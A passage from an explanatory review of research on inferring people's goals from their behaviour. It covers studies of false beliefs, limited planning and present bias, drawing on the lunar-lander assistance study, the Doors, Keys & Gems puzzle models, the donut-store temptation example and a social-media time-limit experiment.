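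Without help, the players often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program searched 100 versions of the game for an internal model that would explain this. The versions differed in seven settings, such as engine power and speed, and speed mattered most. The players' actions made more sense for a slower version of the game, with weaker forces and a slower spacecraft.

The program then used this model to help. Each time the player pressed a key, it worked out what the player expected to happen next, and then took whichever action would come closest to producing that result in the real game. Formally, if the player chose action h in situation s, the program chose the action a that minimised

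D( T(s′ | s, h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If a player wanted to drift slightly to the left and pressed a key that would really have sent the spacecraft tumbling, the program would look for an action that produced a slight drift.

The program did not need to know where the player wanted to land, because it looked only one step ahead. The player still chose the destination, and someone who wanted to hover or fly away would in principle have received the same kind of help.

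With help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Reddy and colleagues plot the rates instead of listing them, but their test statistics, F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, are so large that every player must have crashed less often with help and at least 11 of the 12 must have succeeded more often. The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%. The players also switched between controls more quickly, going from 18 to 84 actions a minute, which helped them keep the spacecraft stable.

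The players rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
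| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

All the changes were statistically significant except the one in "my actions were carried out." So players felt more strongly that the game was doing what they meant, even though the program was replacing some of their actions. The help was still far from perfect, since players on average disagreed with "I didn't crash."

### Did the players really have a false belief?

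The study gives stronger evidence that the help worked than that it worked for the reason given. Nobody knows what the players believed, so Reddy and colleagues could not check the internal model directly. They treat the success of the help as a reason to trust the model.

But a player who knows how fast the spacecraft falls may still react too late. That player's actions would also look better suited to a slower game, and slowing the spacecraft down would help that player too. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the mistakes of the simulated people on the grid might come entirely from being unable to choose the right action in time. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding.

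The model was also the same for everyone. The program helped each new player using a model fitted to earlier players' unassisted rounds, and a model later fitted to the new player's own rounds was the same. This may be because the players shared a false belief about gravity, or equally because they shared ordinary human reaction times.

An experimenter could pause the game and ask players where the spacecraft will be in two seconds. If they predict this accurately and still crash, a false belief is probably not the main problem. Whether players crash because of a false belief or slow reactions matters little to a program that only adjusts the controls, but it matters a great deal to a teacher, because a physics lesson won't help players who react too slowly.

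Adjusting the controls also leaves any false belief in place. The players felt that they improved more with help, but they were getting better at the assisted game. A helper could try to correct the belief instead. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, modelled how people's beliefs about a machine change as they use it, and had a robotic arm teach its remote operators to control it better. They conclude that a robot can influence human learning this way, though how best to do it remains an open problem.

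### False beliefs in feedback

People also teach machines what they want by judging what the machines do, and false beliefs can affect those judgments. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. It sensibly cleans everywhere except the living room, which has one. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating, and the robot may conclude that the owner dislikes the way it cleaned the other rooms. A reward function learned from such ratings mixes what the owner wants with what the owner believes about the robot, as Gong (2022) explains in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*

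In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 people to test how much beliefs affect feedback. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling down a hole. The goal was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied what people believed about the ground.

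All participants first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly gave each person maps that showed one or the other. The participants then read either that the ground was stable, so walking next to a hole was safe, or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes, so Elfie might fall in. They rated how likely she was to slip on a route along the edge, and then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and plan again. They never saw her walk any of the routes, so they could not find out for themselves whether the ground was slippery.

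Shaheen and colleagues scored how closely each person's feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground as opposed to stable ground. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the instructions' effect on this score came from the change in perceived risk. The estimates below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Maps with grass | Maps with ice |
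|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "stable" instructions on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Increase in cautious feedback for each unit of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the instructions on feedback through perceived risk | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Remaining effect of the instructions on feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

People who read that the ground was stable thought slipping was less likely and gave less cautious feedback. Perceived risk accounted for about 56% of the instructions' total effect among people whose maps showed grass and 33% among those whose maps showed ice. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so a robot's designers probably can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

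The remaining effect is harder to interpret. Some of it may still come from beliefs about the ground, because a single rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure of belief. People may also have taken the instructions as a hint about which routes to choose. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling people what to do, but one set of instructions began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!" Those words could have changed how much weight people gave to safety, which would be a change in the goal.

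The middle step of the analysis is also weaker than the rest because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not perceived risk. Naturally cautious people may have both rated the edge as more dangerous and preferred safer routes. Measuring people's beliefs and route choices before the instructions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The trial used a simple grid and drastically different instructions, and 81% of the participants were undergraduates, nearly all at one university. It is good evidence that beliefs can change feedback when the goal stays the same, but it doesn't show how often people who train real machines have false beliefs, or how large the effects are.

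### When the inferred preference is the opposite of the real one

A person's false belief can lead a program to infer the opposite of their goal. Gong and Zhang simulated a person who rated a robot's behaviour but thought its "up" and "down" actions were reversed. If the person wanted the robot to go to the top of the map, they would rate the "down" action highly. A program that assumed the person understood the robot would infer that they wanted it at the bottom.

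In the simulation, two methods that ignored false beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true rewards, with distances of 23.3 and 26.7 from them. Gong and Zhang's method, which inferred the person's goals and beliefs together, got much closer, with a distance of 12.2. A variant of SERD also pointed in the right direction, with a distance of 16.4. But the test favoured Gong and Zhang's method, because the simulated ratings came from the kind of person it was built for.

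Gong and Zhang also ran a small study in which people watched a robot fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot could use an umbrella to stay dry, but this might make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses for each. Before watching, people thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella (3.58 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.92 for the wheeled robot), although it was less likely to in the experiment's setup. People also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

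Going by the ratings people gave afterwards, Gong and Zhang's method correctly inferred that they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. A version that ignored false beliefs inferred that they cared more about keeping the robot on wheels dry. That version reversed the order of the two groups, but it did not conclude that anyone wanted a wet robot. The result is suggestive at best, because each group had only 12 people and they answered only one question about what they cared about.

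Joint inference worked here but did badly for Reddy and colleagues. The two studies used different data and algorithms, so they are not directly comparable, but Gong and Zhang's starting assumptions about which goals and beliefs are likely may be part of the reason. In the corridor example, the button presses would fit either door equally well, but assuming that people rarely think a left arrow means right would favour the left-hand door.

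Gong and Zhang argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, because they assume a particular way people turn goals and beliefs into ratings. They are right that this blocks the theorem's proof, which depends on being free to choose any planner. But they accept that more than one combination of goal and belief can still fit the same ratings. The result therefore depends on whether the starting assumptions suit the person, which we can't tell from the ratings alone.

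### When does a false belief matter?

Not every false belief misleads a helper. A driver may be wrong about how long a mountain road takes, but if they would never use it anyway, the mistake doesn't affect what we infer from their driving. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested this idea with simulated people who had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. They underestimated that chance, and the program inferring their goals didn't know this. The paper reports that the program's errors about the goals were small when the false belief changed the people's behaviour only slightly. In at least one of the environments, the change in behaviour predicted those errors better than the size of the mistake in the belief did.

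A helper can therefore concentrate on the beliefs that affect the choices at hand. It may be enough to ask the person about them, or to give the person better information and watch what they do next. Seeing an action's consequences might also correct a false belief, but as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may never let a robot try the action that would prove them wrong. If Elfie's planner always steers her away from the edge, nobody finds out that the ground there is firm. Many of the London commuters may have been in the same position until the strike closed their usual stations.

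## How can limited planning be told apart from an unusual goal?

Someone can understand exactly how the world works and still make mistakes because they don't plan far enough ahead. Researchers at MIT have studied this with a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once.

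In a simple version, the yellow gem lies in the open, the red gem is behind one door and the blue gem is behind two. The player starts with one key, and two more are in a locked storeroom. A player who wants the blue gem should use the first key to open the storeroom, take the two keys inside and then open both doors. If the player instead walks past the storeroom and uses the first key on the nearer of the two doors, they get stuck at the other one.

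A player who thinks only a few steps ahead may well open the near door, because that brings them closer to the blue gem. The same player will probably repeat the mistake in any maze where the trouble lies just past the last step they consider, so it isn't random. It isn't a sign of another goal either, because if the two extra keys were lying in front of the near door, the player would pick them up and get the blue gem.

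An observer who assumes good planning with a little noise will misread the player. Opening the near door ruins the player's chances of getting the blue gem or the red one, but someone who wants the yellow gem loses only a few steps. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the observer expects a player to open that door 2% of the time if they want the blue or the red gem and 5% of the time if they want the yellow one. If all three gems seemed equally likely beforehand, the observer gives yellow a probability of 5/9, or 56%, and blue only 22%. An observer who allows for short-sighted planning might expect a player who wants the blue gem to open the door 40% of the time. With the other two figures unchanged, the probability of blue is 40/47, or 85%.

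### A player with a limited search budget

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, wrote a model of this kind of player. It has four steps:

1. Draw a search budget, which is the largest number of situations to consider before moving. The budget varies from one bout of planning to the next, and averaged 38 in their main tests.
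2. Search for a route, giving priority to situations that seem close to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, follow the route found so far, even if it stops short of the goal.
4. At the end of that route, or when something unexpected happens, draw a new budget and search again.

During the search, the probability of considering situation s next is proportional to

exp( −[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ )

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the distance from s to the goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. In the maze, the estimate leaves out locked doors, so the spot just behind the near door looks promising. A small budget may run out before the search gets any further.

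The rough guess also explains why the player moves at all. The gem is the only reward in the maze, so a player who ignored everything beyond the next few steps would have no reason to choose one direction over another until the gem was that close.

The formula looks like the one for noisy rationality, but the noise affects what the player thinks about rather than what they do. Once the player has a plan, they carry it out. This makes each move more informative, because the player turns round only when a new plan requires it, while a noisy-rational player may turn round at any moment for no reason.

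### Working backwards from the moves

An observer can run the model in reverse with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) · Σ P(plans | goal) · P(moves | plans)

The sum covers every series of partial plans the player might have made, which is too many to check, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a sample. Their program starts with guesses that each pair a gem with a partial plan for getting it. After every move, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others. From time to time, it replaces poor guesses with copies of better ones. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it. The total weight of the guesses that involve the blue gem is the estimated probability that the player wants it. Because early moves can be misleading, the program can also bring back guesses about a gem it had ruled out.

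MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* compares inferring someone's goals to watching a friend cook. Once the friend has made dough, you can rule out everything except baked goods and guess that they might slice apples next. You don't have to work through every recipe in advance. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, says that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do."

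### How well does it work?

In one test, a player who wanted the blue gem wasted the key much as described above. The program identified the blue gem as the player's goal when the player turned towards the near door, two steps before the key was gone, so a helper would have had just enough time to say something.

For comparison, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a noisy-rational program. It ranked the red gem highest, even after the player had wasted the key, partly because it discounts rewards that take longer to reach. The program therefore gives a distant gem little value at the start and predicts that a player who wants it will wander almost at random. As a result, it counts purposeful walking as evidence that the player wants something nearer.

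The noisy-rational program also did badly when a player went the wrong way and turned back to fetch another key. People watching concluded that the player wanted the blue gem after all, but the program still gave the yellow gem a high probability because it treated turning back as one more random move. Both programs were compared with the average judgements of only eight people across ten paths, six of which involved detours or failure. The limited-planning program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with those judgements, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rational program.

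A larger test covered four tasks: the gem puzzle, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, spelling words with blocks, and attacking computer servers. The table shows how often each program ranked the right goal first after seeing three-quarters of a path and its average computing time per step.

| Task | Limited planning | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality, paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
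| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gem puzzle (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block words (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary noisy-rational program did no better than chance on the gem puzzle and the server attacks, mostly because it never finished its computation. It has to work out the value of every situation for every possible goal before it can interpret a single move. When the researchers gave it the upcoming situations in advance, it beat the limited-planning program on all four tasks at this stage, although it had been behind on three of them halfway through. A real helper can't know those situations in advance, so the limited-planning program's saving in computation matters, but these results don't show that noisy rationality is a worse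 theory of mistakes.

The test also favoured limited planning, because the imperfect paths came from the same model that the program assumed. In a fairer test, using paths from five human players, the program ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% with the blocks.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

People can also fail when their planning is fine. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the model to cover three kinds of mistake:

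- Mistaken goals: the person briefly confuses what they want with something similar, and for instance spells "paer" with the blocks instead of "pear".
- Mistaken plans: the person doesn't think far enough ahead, and for instance covers a block that they will need later.
- Mistaken actions: the person has a good plan but carries it out wrongly, and for instance drops a block in the wrong place.

A mistaken goal in this sense is a lapse that the person would correct once they noticed it. A wrong-goal explanation usually involves a more lasting goal, like that of the traveller who steadily collects worthless loyalty points.

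The size of a detour often helps distinguish a mistaken plan from a mistaken action. Someone who takes one step out of the house and goes back for their keys may have moved too soon, but if they get as far as the bus stop before turning back, they probably didn't think about the keys when they planned the trip.

Alanqary and colleagues tested which model best predicts what people infer from such mistakes. They showed people animations of the gem puzzle and the block task, pausing to ask which goals seemed most likely. They analysed answers from 18 people for the puzzle and 27 for the blocks. They then compared the average answers with the predictions of the full model, versions that left out one kind of mistake, and noisy rationality.

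The full model matched people best overall, with correlations of 0.87 for the puzzle and 0.86 for the blocks. In one puzzle, the player wasted a key on the first door to a gem and could no longer get it. People knew this but still recognised at once that the player wanted that gem, while the noisy-rational model's guess shifted towards the only gem that needed no key. When a player spelled "paer", people understood that the player meant "pear", but the noisy-rational model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

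Simpler models sometimes did as well as the full model or better. In the puzzle, models with only noisy actions did slightly better on paths that contained only mistaken actions. In the block task, noisy rationality matched people well even on mistaken plans, perhaps because the players corrected them after only one or two extra moves. A separate model of planning seems to matter most when a short-sighted plan leads to a long detour or a dead end.

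These experiments tested whether a model agrees with observers. They did not test whether observers are right about real people, because the researchers designed the paths and decided what each player wanted. Observers were also better at inferring goals than at explaining mistakes. They noticed 81% of the mistakes in the puzzle and 70% in the block task, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. A human helper could have the same problem, knowing what someone wants but not what went wrong.

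### Can we measure how far someone looks ahead?

If people differ in how far ahead they plan, a helper would want to know how far a particular person plans. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate both this and the person's goal from behaviour.

An example shows what kind of evidence helps distinguish limited planning from an unusual goal. Someone in a maze goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to find. The maze then changes so that the route to the orange star is harder to work out but the same length, and the person goes to the blue star. Noisy rationality can't explain the change, because neither option has become better or worse. Impatience can't explain it either, because the orange star takes no more time to reach than before. A limited planning budget can explain it, but so could a dislike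 of mental effort, which some people would count as part of the person's goal.

Jacob and colleagues estimate a person's budget using search methods that can stop at any time and still give an answer. One run to the maximum length shows what the person would have done with that budget and with every smaller one. The program can then look for the combination of goal and budget that makes the observed choices most likely.

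In simulated mazes with five players who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, the program inferred the players' planning budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a noisy-rational model. But the simulated players planned exactly as the program assumed. In human chess games, where the researchers assumed everyone wanted to win, the program predicted 44.17% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.77% predicted by a rival search model that adjusted a different setting. As expected, the estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move.

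How far people look ahead can also change from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers people crossing a simulated road or overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The researchers' program learned one reward function for each task, along with a planning depth that could vary with the situation. It predicted 64.7% of choices in the crossing task and 71.8% in the driving task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard program built on the assumption that people look ahead indefinitely.

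The program may still have measured people's foresight incorrectly. A program that copied people's choices, without any theory of goals or planning, predicted them even better (68.9% and 79.4%). The estimate of how people's planning depth changed near other cars on the highway also varied a lot when the researchers retrained the program. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure. If the estimated depth falls when people have less time to think, it is more likely to reflect planning.

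Some researchers treat a short planning horizon and a steep discount on the future as the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), for example, represents the horizon by the discount factor and infers a separate discount factor for each person, assuming that they all share one reward function. This may be enough for predicting behaviour. But a helper needs to know whether a person has considered a distant reward and cares little about it, or has never considered it, because a reminder would help only in the second case.

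The choice of test also matters, because looking three steps ahead makes no difference in a task that ends after two. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated people who looked one, two or three steps ahead through branching paths with hidden rewards. The paper's method correctly identified how far ahead they looked 33% of the time when the paths had two levels, which is chance, and 72% of the time when the paths had six. Observing someone in easy situations may therefore reveal nothing about how they plan.

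### What players say about their mistakes

Researchers can also find out what people are thinking by having them say it aloud. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions, in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The study matches what 64 people said to what they did across 144 completed games.

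The recordings help to explain moves that would otherwise be ambiguous. Someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a false belief. With the players' words, the game's code and the results of each move, the researchers sorted errors into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Recorded | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief: the player accepts a rule that the game does not follow | 15 | 11 |
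| Planning error: an attempt fails to reach a goal or subgoal that the player has stated | 1,002 | 916 |
| Execution error: the player presses or clicks something they didn't intend to | 136 | 134 |

They also recorded 79 occasions when players said they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation for it, and 57 when players hadn't worked out the goal of a level.

Liu and colleagues report these numbers as counts, not as shares of all errors. Shares would be misleading because one wrong belief can cause many failed attempts. "Planning error" is also a very broad category. In one example, a player put an orange object in place, then moved a yellow one and found that this moved the orange object too. That counts as a planning error, but the player's planning may have been fine given what they knew. The figures therefore don't show that people fail mainly because they don't look far enough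 ahead.

The small number of wrong beliefs is probably an undercount. Players often don't mention what they believe, and the study doesn't count tentative guesses as beliefs. The researchers found 593 wrong beliefs in 119 games completed by language models, but they note that the models write down their conclusions much more explicitly than people do. The study also leaves out people's unfinished games, so it misses any errors that made someone give up.

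Speaking may change how people think. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of 94 studies found that people perform the same when they voice their thoughts, but better when researchers ask them to explain those thoughts. The ARC-AGI-3 players may fall in between, since they were told that a detailed explanation mattered more than speed. Spoken reports also leave out automatic reactions, because people can only put into words the thoughts they are paying attention to, as *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* points out.

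Even so, spoken thoughts can improve models of people's choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), a language model wrote programs to predict people's choices, using either their past choices alone or both their past choices and their spoken thoughts. Including the spoken thoughts led to a better-fitting program for 59.7% of the 72 participants.

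What people say is most useful for identifying the goal they are pursuing at the moment, but it can't establish whether that goal is good for them.

### What kind of help fits each mistake?

If the player wants the blue gem and still has the key, a hint about the next steps, such as "there are two doors", may be enough. Jacob and colleagues suggest giving this kind of hint at the start of the route to someone whose planning budget is too small to find the way. The player can keep the same goal and do the rest alone.

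If someone often plans badly, it may be better to correct the way they plan. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game in which people moved a spider three steps through a web to collect rewards. The rewards were hidden, and people paid a small fee to reveal each one before moving, which showed how they planned. The largest gains and losses came at the last step, so the best strategy was to look there first.

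Some people practised with feedback on their planning, meaning which rewards they chose to reveal, some with feedback on their moves, and some with none. When they then played without help, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the best possible, the planning group scored 94.4 on average. The group given feedback on moves scored 73.5, no better than the 77.0 of the group given none. Feedback on planning also improved scores in a different game that required planning five steps ahead. Everyone had the same goal in these games, so the low scores probably came from poor planning. The result is little evidence about people who look only at the near future because that is what they care about.

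Someone who merely clicked in the wrong place usually needs no help, and neither does someone who wants the yellow gem and opened a door out of curiosity. Leaving people alone with a bad plan can also be reasonable if they can undo it, as the ARC-AGI-3 players usually did. Waiting is riskier in the gem puzzle, where a player who uses the only key on the wrong door can't get it back.

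## Is giving in to temptation a preference or a mistake?

Some people plan far enough ahead and then don't follow the plan. A common cause is present bias, the tendency to give a reward extra weight when it is close at hand. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April, most would rather put the work off, although the work is the same.

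Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example with money. Someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + k·d, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1 and the delay in days, the two payments compare as follows:

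| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | $100 |

Even a very impatient person can have time-consistent preferences. Under the standard model, exponential discounting, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Someone who would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow would then also choose $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31 days.

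Many economists use a simpler version of present bias, in which the person multiplies all future effort and rewards by a number b below 1. (They usually call it β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) uses this version to show how someone can start a project and then drop it. The project has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and finishing it earns a reward of 7. With b = ½, the whole project seems at the start to take 1 + ½ · 4 = 3 units of effort and the reward seems worth ½ · 7 = 3.5, so the person begins. After the first step, the remaining effort counts in full as 4 and the reward still seems worth 3.5, so the person gives up.

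This person is naive, meaning they don't foresee their own change of mind. A sophisticated person has the same bias but knows it, so they would foresee quitting after the first step and would not start.

### The case that there is no mistake

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even strong addictions could be rational. In their theory, a rational person follows one consistent plan to get as much value as possible over their life. A good is addictive if consuming more of it now makes the person consume more of it later. A rational smoker knows this and weighs the future harm when deciding whether to smoke. The theory also allows the smoker to care very little about the future, in which case the harm hardly affects the decision.

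Becker and Murphy use the theory to explain behaviour that looks like weakness of will. People may try several ways of quitting and fail because they don't know which method suits them. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs. Addicts may well be miserable, since grief or stress often starts an addiction, but on this view stopping them would make them more miserable.

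The theory predicts that if smokers look ahead, they will cut down as soon as they learn that the price will rise, because smoking less now makes it easier to smoke less later. Gruber and Köszegi tested this in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) by looking at cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet introduced. Using birth records that show how much mothers smoked, they found that smoking fell before the taxes took effect.

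That result counts against the idea that smokers ignore the future, but it doesn't show that they are consistent, because Gruber and Köszegi worked out that present-biased smokers would also cut down in advance. Their data could not separate the two models. If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others, but if they are present-biased, it should also cover some of the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm to themselves at $30.45 a pack in lost years of life. Even a modest bias (b = 0.9 from one month to the next) would justify an extra tax of at least about $1 a pack.

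Smokers' predictions are harder to reconcile with a consistent plan. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey that followed up American high-school seniors after five years. Among the seniors who had smoked more than a pack a day, 72% of those who expected to keep smoking were still smoking, compared with 74% of those who expected to stop.

### Alice, Beth and the donut store

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for present bias. In their examples, people walk around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it leads past the second donut store and she goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the first store, which was closer. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the second donut store, and she eats at the cafe.

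Present bias can explain both walks. In the program, each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a step later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that donuts are worth 12 on arrival and −6 a step later, when the person regrets them. The cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 20 a step later. Overall, then, the cafe is better by 20 to 6. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, where each step on the map is one unit of delay, the options look like this:

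| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second donut store |
|---|---|---|
| First donut store, 4 steps away | 1.4 | |
| Second donut store, 5 steps away | 1.1 | 9 |
| Cafe by the short route, 8 steps away | 2.0 | 4 |
| Cafe by the long route, 11 steps away | 1.5 | |

Alice is naive. She takes the short route to the cafe because that plan has the highest value at the start, 2.0, and she expects to feel the same way when she reaches the donut store. At the door, donuts are worth 9 to her and the cafe only 4. Beth is sophisticated. She correctly predicts that the short route would end in donuts, so her best option is the long route, at 1.5.

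Like the program for the gem puzzle, this one uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the person's steps, but it infers goals, beliefs and bias together. It tries many combinations of how much the person values each restaurant, which ones they think are open, how steeply they discount, how noisily they choose, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated.

If Alice knows the area and the two donut stores are identical, the program infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, but not so much more that she could have walked past the store. With the numbers above, the cafe must be worth between 14 and 45.

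Beth's detour becomes ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She may have been avoiding donuts or going to buy noodles. The program keeps both explanations and links each to a different goal. The more firmly Beth believed that the noodle shop was open, the more she must have wanted to eat there.

People explain the walks much as the program does. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. This group rated temptation the best explanation of both walks. Others saw a single walk without that background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned temptation less often than a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer donut store was open, or a simple preference, such as liking the second store better. The program also ranked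 temptation below these explanations, because temptation explains the walk only under a narrow range of values. A single lapse is therefore weak evidence of present bias unless we know some of the person's earlier choices.

In the last experiment, the same person chose donuts on two of three trips and took Beth's detour to the cafe on the other. A program without present bias infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The full program assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of 50 people agreed.

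This is weaker support than it may seem, because 27 people chose the cafe and 23 chose donuts, nearly an even split. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual formula for a 95% interval gives about 14. The experiment suggests that many people don't simply count choices, but it can't show that they were right, because the walker was invented.

The program's answer also depends on what counts as a preference. Evans and colleagues define it by the total value of each restaurant before discounting. They treat the discounting as a bias, which is a normative assumption. Someone who thinks wanting donuts now is part of what Alice wants could accept every probability the program produces and still say she got what she preferred.

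### An experiment on social media

Real people can show more directly whether they endorse what they do when tempted. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied 1,933 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study ran from March to July 2020 and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

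One randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using social media is partly a habit. But a habit is not in itself a mistake, and Becker and Murphy's theory would predict the same pattern.

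Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people look ahead by announcing the payments three weeks early. Participants correctly predicted that using the apps less would make it easier to keep their use down. Yet before the payments began, they cut their use by only about 12% as much as they would have if they had fully taken this into account.

Another randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Participants could reopen it immediately or after a delay of up to 20 minutes, though in some cases they could not reopen it at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid. At some point, 89% set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

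### Why would anyone pay for a limit?

A person with consistent preferences has no reason to block an option they don't intend to use, and blocking it could get in their way if something unexpected came up. Kleinberg and Oren make the general point that removing options can help a person who is inconsistent over time but never one who is consistent. Economists therefore look for commitment devices, which are arrangements people use to restrict their own later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that researchers treat these devices as "smoking guns" for inconsistent preferences.

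Gruber and Köszegi distinguish commitment devices from quitting aids. Nicotine gum would be a quitting aid, because it makes not smoking more bearable, and a smoker whose preferences are consistent over time might well use it. In one study they cite, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. This commitment device just makes smoking worse, so it makes sense only for someone who expects to be tempted.

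The time limits also work by making an option worse, and participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three weeks. Twenty-four percent said they valued being paid to cut their phone use partly because it gave them an incentive, even if it meant earning less money.

The limits also help rule out the explanation that people stay on social media because everyone else does. Someone in that position may wish the platform didn't exist, but quitting by themselves would cut them off from their friends. They would want everyone to use it less, which a limit on their own phone wouldn't achieve.

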